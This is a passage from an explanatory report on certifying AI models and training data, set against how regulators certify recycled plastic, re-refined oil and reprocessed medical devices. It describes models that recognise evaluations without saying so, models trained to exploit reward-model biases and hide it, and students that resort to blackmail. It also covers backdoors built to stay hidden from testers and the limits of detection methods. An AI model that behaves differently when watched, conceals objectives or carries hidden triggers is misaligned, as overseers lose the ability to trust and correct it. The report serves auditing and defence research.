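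A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. It succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. The researchers matched test cases with real ones only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A tester can't simply assume that tests make a model look better than it is and subtract a fixed amount.

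Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test won't solve the problem either, because models often don't mention tests they recognise. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic has also looked for awareness inside its models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

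Test results can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. Comparisons of ordinary answers may be less affected by models detecting tests, since a request to continue a Wikipedia paragraph gives little sign of being one. Tests of harmful actions are harder to disguise. OpenAI found that models can detect inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations, and that a new generation of models may detect that a setting is artificial even if the previous generation did not.

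### When matching answers are enough

Comparing answers is a good way to find the many faults that are neither rare nor hidden. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even similar models tend to differ. The test detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and rejected none of 16 genuine models. In the owl experiment, asking the student and the control for their favourite animal about 20 times each would usually reveal the difference. The tester would have to think to ask about animals, but wouldn't need the training data or the weights.

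Whether this is enough depends largely on who can choose the model's inputs. Suppose a museum wants to label 200,000 old photographs with a cheap reused classifier. It can have the trusted model label a random 3,000 of them and compare the two models' labels. If they agree on every photograph, the museum can be 95 per cent confident that the models disagree on fewer than about 200 in the whole collection. Untested kinds of input aren't a concern here, because the sample comes from the photographs that the classifier will label. A backdoor that none of the photographs activates would do the museum no harm.

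A bank that uses the same classifier to check photographs sent in by customers faces a different risk, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a photograph. A backdoor that would never activate by chance could work every time. Even perfect agreement on millions of past photographs would not rule out such a backdoor, so the bank needs evidence from the model's history or its weights.

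## Can examining the weights settle the question?

A tester who has the weights can run the model on a text and record its internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The tester can also calculate how a small change to the input would affect the answer, or alter the activity directly and see what happens. These methods can help find backdoors and inherited traits, which must be in the weights if they affect how the model behaves. They can't show whether the developer had permission to use a record, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

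Nobody can find a fault just by reading a model's weights. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, and a trigger or preference is normally spread across many of them. Each method therefore tests for one kind of trace and may miss faults that leave other kinds.

### Searching for a trigger

A tester who tries strings at random has almost no chance of finding even a three-token trigger. Gradients make the search far more efficient. The tester picks a suspicious output, starts from an arbitrary string, and uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make that output more likely. After many replacements, the string may have the same effect as the trigger, even if the words differ.

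*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests of this approach on language models. In one set of tests, each model design had ten poisoned and ten clean versions, and the triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. The detection score was the share of harmless prompts on which the recovered trigger produced the recovered output. The clean versions matter because a long search can sometimes find a string that makes a clean model misbehave too.

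This kind of search depends on a fixed trigger and an output that the tester can guess or recover. The TrojAI tests also included a backdoor that needed one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. A search that varies only the user's message could easily miss it.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, can look for a backdoor without a guess about its output, because it relies on models memorising some of the poisoned examples they trained on. The scanner has the model write text without a prompt, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million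 and 14 billion weights. On six models with a backdoor whose output varied more, which made them write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of correctly clearing all 13. If a buyer scanned 1,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors like those in the test, the scanner would catch about nine, but it might also wrongly flag as many as 200 clean ones.

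The scanner may also miss a trigger that is a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's score, based on internal activity, ranked that text second, between a string of digits and some arithmetic. An inspector who didn't already know the trigger would have had little reason to pick it out.

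### Probing internal activity

A probe checks whether a model's internal activity resembles a state that the tester has seen before. The simplest kind takes the average activity in examples of bad behaviour, subtracts the average in ordinary examples, and uses the difference as a direction:

score = activity · (bad average − ordinary average)

Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers. They average (0.8, 0.1) before a harmful answer and (0.2, 0.5) before an ordinary one, so the difference is (0.6, −0.4). New activity of (0.7, 0.2) scores 0.34, while (0.2, 0.6) scores −0.12, so the probe would flag only the first. Real models have thousands of numbers at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

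Probes have done very well on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that, given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one ordinary case, the probe scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The probe worked even when the examples used to build it contained no hint of the trigger.

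But the probe can only react to a trigger that somebody has entered, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for certifying one beforehand. Even for monitoring, rare triggers are a problem. Suppose the probe catches 99 per cent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered request it catches.

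Knowing the trigger makes detection much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German when given a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, programs that break internal activity into many features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the language switch, so deleting them might leave the backdoor working.

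### Comparing a model with its parent

A tester who has both a fine-tuned model and its parent can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run both models on the same text and compare their activity. The difference should reflect the fine-tuning. Egan and colleagues search for a teacher's traits this way, and the same kind of comparison can establish that one model descends from another.

Examining the weights can be surprisingly informative. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues, who found that simple techniques could reveal what some models had been fine-tuned on. Those models had trained on a narrow set of invented documents, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many things at once. A heavily retrained model such as Composer 2.5 may differ from its parent in so many ways that comparing the two is hardly easier than studying the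 whole model.

The tester also has to trust the parent, because subtracting one model from the other removes most of the evidence of a backdoor that both contain.

### Translating activity into words

Anthropic has developed a way to describe internal activity in ordinary English, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of internal activity into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the list from that text alone. The researchers measure success as

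share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activity)

The finished tools reconstructed 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, and a rare fault could be in the 20 to 40 per cent that they lost.

The method assumes that a text good enough for reconstruction is also true, but training doesn't require this. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often correct. The team could check this only for claims about the input, because nobody has known correct answers for what a model is "thinking".

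The tool has helped to trace at least one contaminant that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's translations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. However, the team was looking for the cause of behaviour it had already seen, whereas a certifier has to find faults that nobody has noticed.

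Translation may also reveal when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected signs that Opus 4.6 recognised the test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. But on a test of blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The researchers had translated only 50 tokens from each long answer, mostly from parts where the model did not express that awareness.

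### Anthropic's auditing game

To find out whether such methods work, researchers need a model with a known fault. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The study had supposedly found 52 biases in how reward models score answers. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

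Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result shows that access matters, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it doesn't show how much each helped.

Later experiments suggest that access to the data accounted for much of the success in finding the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier auditing agents (AI systems that carry out the investigation themselves) succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one that was not trained on them. Agents using the new translation tool could find the objective without any training data. However, agents that could search the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately,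 and the translations gave them no added advantage.

The choice of layer also mattered. When a tool was trained on activity near the middle of the model, its output mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. When a tool was trained on activity from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned particular biases but not what connected them. A tester examining an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

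### A larger set of planted faults

AuditBench contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

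| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools were black-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but they made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with stronger training against confession, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence and the agent ignored it or mistook it for noise.

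These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Every model tested had a behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. It might do so often, because it was allowed ten guesses.

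Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones in some ways and harder in others. The researchers trained each AuditBench model intensively on one behaviour, which can leave clearer traces than a trait picked up from varied data. But they also trained the models to hide that behaviour, which doesn't usually happen with an accidental fault. The scanner's fixed phrases resemble some real attacks, but a buyer can learn little from them about inherited traits. A detection rate from any of these tests is therefore hard to apply to a model whose fault, if any, arose differently.

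### Backdoors that stay hidden from a tester with the weights

Besides their theorem about testers who see only answers, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient tester, even one who has the weights and the training data. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that passes each input through a fixed layer of random numbers and trains only a simple classifier on the result. They gave a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Both results depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

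*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended this to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the model afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. A company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof needs a very strong form of obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use, and the version for language models needs a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

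*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. The paper covers networks with many layers in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and compresses the input, the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

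"Statistically undetectable" means that even unlimited computing power barely helps. If a tester receives an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability, the chance of guessing correctly is at most

(1 + ε) / 2

where ε measures the difference between the two kinds of model. If ε is 0.02, the best possible tester is right 51 per cent of the time. The theorem makes ε small only when the first layer compresses the input heavily, roughly in proportion to the square root of the layer's output size divided by its input size. In the paper's experiment with pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, which gives a square root of 0.57. The guarantee may therefore mean little at that scale, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

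In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) put the 2022 result into practice with ordinary scientific software. The backdoored classifier was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8 against 68.4 per cent), and none of six statistical tests distinguished them. With suitable settings, using the secret key changed more than 99 per cent of the classifier's answers. However, the models were very small, and Collins and colleagues did not show that the underlying mathematical problem is hard at that size. They also used general-purpose tests and checked them only on pairs of clean models, so they did not show that the tests would catch a badly hidden backdoor.

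### How far the proofs apply to real models

Developers don't train language models this way. The first layers of a language model learn from data, and nobody releases models with the kind of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues require. Bogdanov and colleagues defend their conditions by pointing out that engineers do use random layers to compress data, and sometimes make models more robust by limiting how much later layers can magnify differences. But the conditions are restrictive enough that the team avoided building an ordinary ten-category classifier, whose last layers would probably have violated them.

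The proofs therefore don't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a model like Kimi K2.5. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning the training data are probably detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up their traces.

The proofs rule out a test that works for every network, so a certifier who reports finding no backdoor has to specify the kinds of model and backdoor the test can handle. The range of models at risk is also growing. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other 2026 papers on hiding backdoors in more practical image classifiers, though with weaker guarantees.

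In the 2022 and 2026 proofs, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training method and cheats only when choosing the random numbers. An auditor could block these particular backdoors by supplying those numbers, or by making the developer calculate them from data it has already committed to, as Choi and colleagues propose. Either method would work only if used before training.

### What the researchers themselves expect

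Some leading researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have lowered their expectations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that interpretability might be the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explained why he no longer did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by his team that December, describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

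Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire is more hopeful. In October 2026, he argued that models seem opaque largely because researchers have used poor tools. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something harmful when it fires with others. The unexplained 30 per cent also matters for a certificate.

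Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes black-box monitoring less dependable and white-box tools more necessary. Anthropic now monitors deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

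## How do other industries certify recycled material?

Recyclers of plastic bottles face a similar problem. Someone may have kept weedkiller or motor oil in a drinks bottle before throwing it away, and no laboratory can test for every chemical it might have held. Regulators in the United States and Europe still allow recyclers to turn used bottles into new ones, relying mainly on controls over what enters the process and measurements of how well it removes contaminants. The rules for re-refined engine oil and reprocessed medical devices put more weight on how well the product performs.

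### Adding contaminants on purpose

US recyclers can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an informal opinion on their process. The FDA's *Recycled Plastics in Food Packaging* gives them two ways to show that their plastic can replace new plastic. A recycler can control its source so strictly that the plastic cannot have touched anything but food. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for using recycled plastics in food packaging* suggests, for example, collecting only polystyrene cups and food trays. A recycler without that control must use a challenge test to prove that its process removes contaminants. The recycler adds known contaminants to plastic, runs the process and measures how much remains.

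Testers can't add every possible contaminant, so they use a few surrogates, each representing a class of chemicals. FDA guidance (2006) sorts contaminants by whether they evaporate easily and whether they are polar, meaning their molecules have a positive and a negative end. These properties affect how strongly a chemical clings to plastic and how easily it escapes.

| Class | Example of a surrogate | What it represents |
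|---|---|---|
| Evaporates easily, polar | Chloroform | Cleaning solvents |
| Evaporates easily, non-polar | Toluene | Cleaning solvents |
| Evaporates slowly, polar | Benzophenone | Pesticides such as diazinon |
| Evaporates slowly, non-polar | Tetracosane | Motor oil |

The test has four steps.

1. The tester soaks flakes of new plastic in a mixture of the surrogates for two weeks at 40°C, shaking them from time to time.
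2. After draining and rinsing the flakes, the tester measures how much of each surrogate they have absorbed.
3. The flakes go through the recycling process.
4. The tester measures the surrogates again.

For most plastics, the FDA also recommends a heavy metal salt as a fifth surrogate. It dropped this recommendation for PET, the plastic used in most drinks bottles, after reviewing a decade of submissions in which the metal was never found in the liquids that stand in for food. Metal salts mostly stay on the surface of PET and wash off. The choice of surrogates is therefore based on years of measurements of how real chemicals behave in a particular plastic.

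The FDA advises against using tests of the bottles a recycler collects to refine estimates of exposure, because those tests cover only bottles collected at one time, and next year's may have held other things.

### From a limit in the diet to a limit in the plastic

The FDA treats a contaminant as a negligible risk if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. For someone who eats and drinks 3 kg a day, that is 1.5 micrograms. The agency assumes that 5 per cent of the diet touches recycled PET, so the food in those packages can contain 20 times as much, or 10 micrograms per kilogram. In its standard example, 45 grams of plastic surround each kilogram of food. If the whole contaminant passed into the food, the plastic could contain

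10 micrograms / 0.045 kg ≈ 220 micrograms per kg

A recycler whose plastic exceeds the contaminant limit can still argue that only part of the contaminant will reach the food, or can mix the plastic with new material.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) does a similar calculation but starts from how dirty the collected bottles are likely to be. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Guidance on the criteria for the evaluation*, take their figure from a survey of 7,000 to 10,000 soft drink bottles in 12 European countries. Three bottles appeared to have held solvents, which put the rate of misuse at 0.03 to 0.04 per cent. The worst of them contained an estimated 4,500 to 6,750 mg of toluene per kilogram of plastic. Diluted among all the clean bottles, that comes to between 1.4 and 2.7 mg/kg, which EFSA rounds up to 3. The amount left after recycling is then

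residue = 3 mg/kg × (1 − cleaning efficiency)

A process that removes 96 per cent of a contaminant leaves 0.12 mg/kg.

To decide whether that is acceptable, EFSA starts from an intake of 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. It considers the risk below this level negligible, even for a chemical whose structure suggests it may damage DNA. Young babies fed on formula made with bottled water are the most exposed, because they may drink 260 ml per kilogram of body weight a day. Their water can therefore contain up to about 0.0096 micrograms of the contaminant per kilogram. EFSA uses a mathematical model to work out how much contaminant in the plastic would produce that level after a year at 25°C. The model is known to overestimate how much contaminant reaches the water, so EFSA first multiplies the permitted level in the water by 5 for small molecules and by 10 for larger ones.

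### A real opinion

In November 2025 an EFSA panel approved the Austrian company EREMA's process, which heats PET flakes under vacuum. *Safety assessment of the process EREMA Vacurema Basic* (Lambré, Crebelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge test. EREMA contaminated green flakes with six surrogate contaminants and fed them into a pilot reactor that was already running with clean, colourless flakes. The two could then be separated by colour.

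| Surrogate | Highest acceptable residue (mg/kg) | Residue (mg/kg) | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenylcyclohexane | 0.13 | 0.108 | 96.4% |
| Toluene | 0.04 | 0.025 | over 99.2% |
| Chlorobenzene | 0.05 | 0.030 | over 99.0% |
| Benzophenone | 0.15 | 0.071 | 97.6% |
| Methyl stearate | 0.29 | 0.060 | 98.0% |
| Methyl salicylate | 0.12 | 0.022 | over 99.3% |

The process passed on all six, though phenylcyclohexane was fairly close and would have failed at an efficiency below about 95.7 per cent. Toluene has a stricter limit because it moves through plastic more easily. A process that removed 96 per cent of each contaminant would leave three times too much toluene, so EFSA could learn very little from a single average efficiency.

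The efficiencies also allow for contamination that may have moved from the green flakes into the colourless ones instead of leaving the reactor. Phenylcyclohexane in the green flakes fell from 430.3 to 4.4 mg/kg, a drop of about 99 per cent. The calculation assumed that the colourless flakes ended up with a tenth of the concentration in the green ones, which reduced the efficiency to 96.4 per cent.

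The panel's approval applies only under certain conditions.

- The plant must run at least as severely as the challenge test, which means controlling the temperature, the vacuum and the time that flakes spend in the reactor.
- The input must be washed and dried PET that met EU food-contact rules when new, with below 5 per cent from non-food uses such as shampoo bottles.
- Manufacturers may use the recycled plastic for any food or drink, including water, stored at room temperature or below. Filling the packages with hot food is allowed, but microwaves and ovens are not covered.

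A recycling process that misses the limit for one use may still be suitable for another. EFSA's *Scientific Guidance*, a set of slides, gives the example of a process that leaves 0.25 mg/kg of phenylcyclohexane in the plastic. This is too much for water bottles made entirely of recycled plastic, but acceptable if half the plastic is new. Fully recycled plastic would be acceptable for fruit juice bottles, since babies drink less juice than water.

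Some of the assumptions are weak. EFSA's 3 mg/kg figure comes from a survey in a project that began in the 1990s, and EFSA found no recent European survey to replace it. It applies the same figure to bottles from outside Europe, though it admits that it cannot assume they are equally clean. A few kinds of carcinogen, including aflatoxin-like compounds, are dangerous even below the intake limit, and EFSA relies on consumers being unlikely to have any. Other assumptions are cautious. For example, EFSA assumes that everything a baby drinks has spent a year in fully recycled plastic.

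### What European law adds

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/1616* (2022) covers the whole chain from collection to the finished bottle, because a good test result for one pilot reactor does not show that a factory will run properly for years. It lists two suitable technologies. For the mechanical recycling of PET, the developer of each process must apply for authorisation, and the European Commission decides after EFSA gives its opinion.

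The other technology is recycling within a closed loop, as when a group of caterers collects and remoulds its own food trays. European law relies on strict source control here. It requires basic cleaning but doesn't require each process to be authorised, because the participants must be able to rule out any contamination beyond surface traces of food and labels. They can't accept trays back from consumers who have taken them home.

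Companies that collect and sort PET bottles need a quality system certified by an independent third party. Each batch of recycled plastic has its own number, and the label on a container sent to a manufacturer gives the percentage of recycled content. A public register lists every decontamination plant. National authorities audit the plants, and a new plant's status changes to "suspended" if they have not confirmed its compliance within a year of the start of production. They can also reject a batch if the recycler's records do not show that it followed the rules, even when they have found no contaminant in the plastic.

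The regulation allows technologies that regulators do not yet understand well, but recyclers using them must at first sample every batch before and after cleaning. The technology's developer must publish a report every six months that identifies at least the 20 most common accidental contaminants in the input. After four such reports, the developer can ask for a formal assessment.

### Engine oil that performs like new

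Used engine oil contains dirt, metal and the remains of old additives. A US rule lets a seller label the re-refined product "substantially equivalent to new oil for use as engine oil" if it passes specified tests. The eCFR's *Test Procedures and Labeling Standards for Recycled Oil* (1995) sets out the rule, which was still in force in June 2026. The tests come from the American Petroleum Institute, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notes they are the same ones used for engine oils generally, "regardless of origin". The seller doesn't have to say which engines the oil came from.

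The label is technically a declaration rather than a certificate, because the manufacturer runs the tests or hires someone to run them, then draws its own conclusion. A seller who uses the label without that evidence risks civil penalties and imprisonment. The FTC began reviewing the rule in 2017 and kept it, changing only the edition of the tests.

This is equivalence by performance, as in the comparison of two models' answers. It works for oil because the claim covers one use and the industry has already agreed what a good engine oil must do. By contrast, Singh found that claims that a compressed model matches the original rarely include even a margin. Oil is also easier to test because no attacker chooses the conditions inside an engine, so an oil that performs well throughout the normal range is unlikely to fail in a way that the tests could not have revealed. The same is largely true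 for a museum that labels its own archive with a reused classifier. It is not true for a bank that accepts photographs from strangers, because an attacker could choose photographs that make the classifier fail.

### Medical devices with a limited number of lives

Some companies collect medical devices sold for single use, clean them and sell them back to hospitals. A 2002 law requires these companies to give the FDA evidence on cleaning, sterilisation and function for many of the devices. The evidence must show that the device is still as safe and effective as a comparable legally marketed one after the maximum number of reprocessings, according to the FDA's *Reprocessing Single-Use Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Reprocessed Single-Use Devices* explains that the reprocessor proposes the maximum but has to support it with data. For example, a company can't claim a maximum of six for a blade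 that cuts properly after five rounds but not after six.

In guidance on reusable medical devices, the FDA describes how manufacturers test their cleaning instructions. They soil a device, sometimes with an artificial mixture, then clean it and measure what is left. A device can pass this challenge test and still fail on performance because repeated cleaning has weakened it. In *CPG Sec. 300.500 Reprocessing of Single Use Devices*, the FDA accepts that some devices may not be suitable for reprocessing.

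The FDA had cleared some reprocessed devices before the law, and it then asked their makers for the additional evidence. Infection Control Today reported that many of the devices could stay on the market after the review but that a significant number could not.

### Can one planted contaminant stand in for another?

The plastic scheme depends on four conditions: contaminants fall into known classes, laboratories can measure the dose, some dose is harmless, and the process works the same way every day. The oil and device schemes rely on these conditions to different degrees. For AI, the first question is whether testers can learn anything about other contaminants by planting one.

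A challenge test is largely possible for copied test questions. NVIDIA in effect ran one when it tried its language-model judge on contaminated samples it had made. A tester could plant exact copies, reworded questions and translations, then report the share of each type that the filter catches. An average across all types could hide one that the filter mostly misses, as it could with toluene and phenylcyclohexane.

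Hidden traits pass from teacher to student much less predictably. Egan and colleagues tested whether preferences for different animals would pass through eight new kinds of training data. At least one preference passed through every kind. In data based on sequences of names, the preferences for all nine animals tested passed on strongly. But when the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not pass on at all. A tester who had planted only the giraffe preference would have wrongly concluded that the summaries were safe.

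Chemists can look up how easily benzophenone evaporates before they test it. Researchers don't yet have an equivalent property that predicts which traits will transfer, and Egan and colleagues leave the reason for the differences to future work. Blank and colleagues' steering experiments may offer a start, since preferences that steering could not produce did not transfer either. If that pattern holds for other models and traits, testers might eventually group traits by how easily steering produces them.

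Deliberate contamination is even harder to deal with. The plastic rules cover "incidental contamination", such as a bottle that someone used for paint thinner. Such contaminants aren't chosen to survive recycling, but someone who plants a backdoor can study the published challenge test and choose a trigger unlike any of the surrogates. Deliberate deception also occurs with physical goods, as fraud in heparin and aircraft parts has shown, but the challenge test was never meant to address it.

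### Dose and harm

A chemist can measure the toluene in a plastic flake without knowing what the flake will be made into. The most direct way so far to measure a hidden trait in training data is to train a student model on the data and see how it behaves, but the result depends on the student. Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients of data from a steered teacher were correlated with the vector used to steer it. This might one day let inspectors measure how much of a trait the data carries, though they would still need to know which trait to look for. Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it cannot reliably filter out subliminal learning.

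The closest thing to a measured cleaning efficiency comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which was trying to explain the effect and not to remove it. The researchers replaced a teacher's number sequences with synthetic ones that kept less of the original data, then calculated

share of trait retained = (synthetic − control) / (original − control)

Each term is the strength of the preference in a student trained on that kind of data. In one case, the strength was 0.617 for the synthetic sequences, 0.671 for the originals and 0.025 for the control, so the student retained 92 per cent of the effect. Across four traits and three versions of a small model, students retained 40 to 92 per cent, which means the replacement removed 8 to 60 per cent of the trait. The uncertainty around the 92 per cent result was wide enough that the replacement may have removed nothing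 in that case. EREMA's reactor had to remove at least 90 per cent of every surrogate, even the one with the most generous limit.

Dilution also works differently for plastic than for training data. Mixing recycled plastic with an equal amount of new plastic halves the concentration of every contaminant, and both regulators accept this as a remedy. Adding clean training data is not a remedy for a backdoor, because it may leave the backdoor intact or even strengthen it.

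It is also unclear how much contaminated training data would be harmless. EFSA's intake limit can cover unidentified chemicals because toxicologists know enough about other chemicals to say what intake is negligible for nearly all of them. A number of poisoned documents too small to plant one simple backdoor might be enough to plant a different one, or to plant one in a larger model. For unlicensed text, the limit is a legal question, and a single book may be too much.

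Setting a limit seems more promising for leaked test questions, because a certifier could base it on how much distortion in the score the buyer will accept. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded versions of half a test also raised scores on the other half, so leaking 1 per cent of the questions might raise the score by more than 1 percentage point. The limit would have to come from experiments on the particular test, and might not hold for another.

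### Does harsher treatment clean better?

EFSA can ask a plant to run "at least as severely" as the challenge test because it knows that higher temperatures, lower pressures and longer times generally remove more contaminant. These settings can affect one another, so a plant that departs from the tested ones has to show that its process is still as safe.

Stricter treatment isn't always safer for data that may carry hidden traits. Hadley and Gultepe found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the transfer instead of disrupting it. Raising an adapter's rank can strengthen a preference up to a point and then weaken it. In the experiments with destructive agents, a strict filter may even have helped the habit pass on. A certificate for such data therefore has to give the exact settings, because it can't promise that any stricter treatment will be at least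 as safe.

Certifying the exact settings may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data affected the transfer much more than the seed used to train the student. Two batches from the same teacher and instructions can therefore have quite different effects. A certifier would have to test each batch, whereas the FDA can largely ignore individual batches once it trusts the process. A simple text filter fits the plastic scheme better. It applies the same eight-word matching rule every time, so its measured efficiency should hold for new data as long as the contaminants resemble those in the test.

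The FDA also considered whether a toxin could build up as people recycle the same plastic many times. Phenylcyclohexane would hardly build up at the removal rate in EREMA's result, 96.4 per cent. If every round added another 3 mg/kg and the process removed that share of the total, the residue would level off at about 0.112 mg/kg, still below the limit of 0.13 mg/kg.

A student model can likewise become the teacher of the next one. Madl found that sycophancy passed to student models at about 63 per cent of its strength. At that rate, a quarter would remain after three generations. But a trait can also grow, as Google DeepMind's student models resorted to blackmail more often than their teachers. A reprocessor of medical devices can test a device after five cycles and make that the limit. A model developer could set a similar limit on generations, but would have to test the model at every generation,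 because a trait that faded in one might return in the next.

### Controlling the source instead

If nobody can show that a process removes hidden traits, the FDA's alternative of controlling the source becomes more attractive. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Because the content made so little difference, the paper considers filtering by content insufficient, but suggests that tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may still work.

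This is a reasonable adaptation of source control, but a weaker one. Caterers in a closed loop know that their trays have held only food. A developer may know which model wrote its data but not what that model learned in training. Source control is more convincing for data that a company's own staff wrote, or for a model trained from random weights on a dataset that the developer committed to beforehand.

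Records for generated data also have to go back further than records for plastic. European recyclers need to trace a batch of bottles only to the place where someone first sorted them, not to each household, because a tested process will deal with most of what people might have put in them. A developer who buys generated data has no such process for hidden traits, so its records need to identify the teacher, the models that taught the teacher, and the data that trained them.

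## How have contaminated inputs passed certification in other industries?

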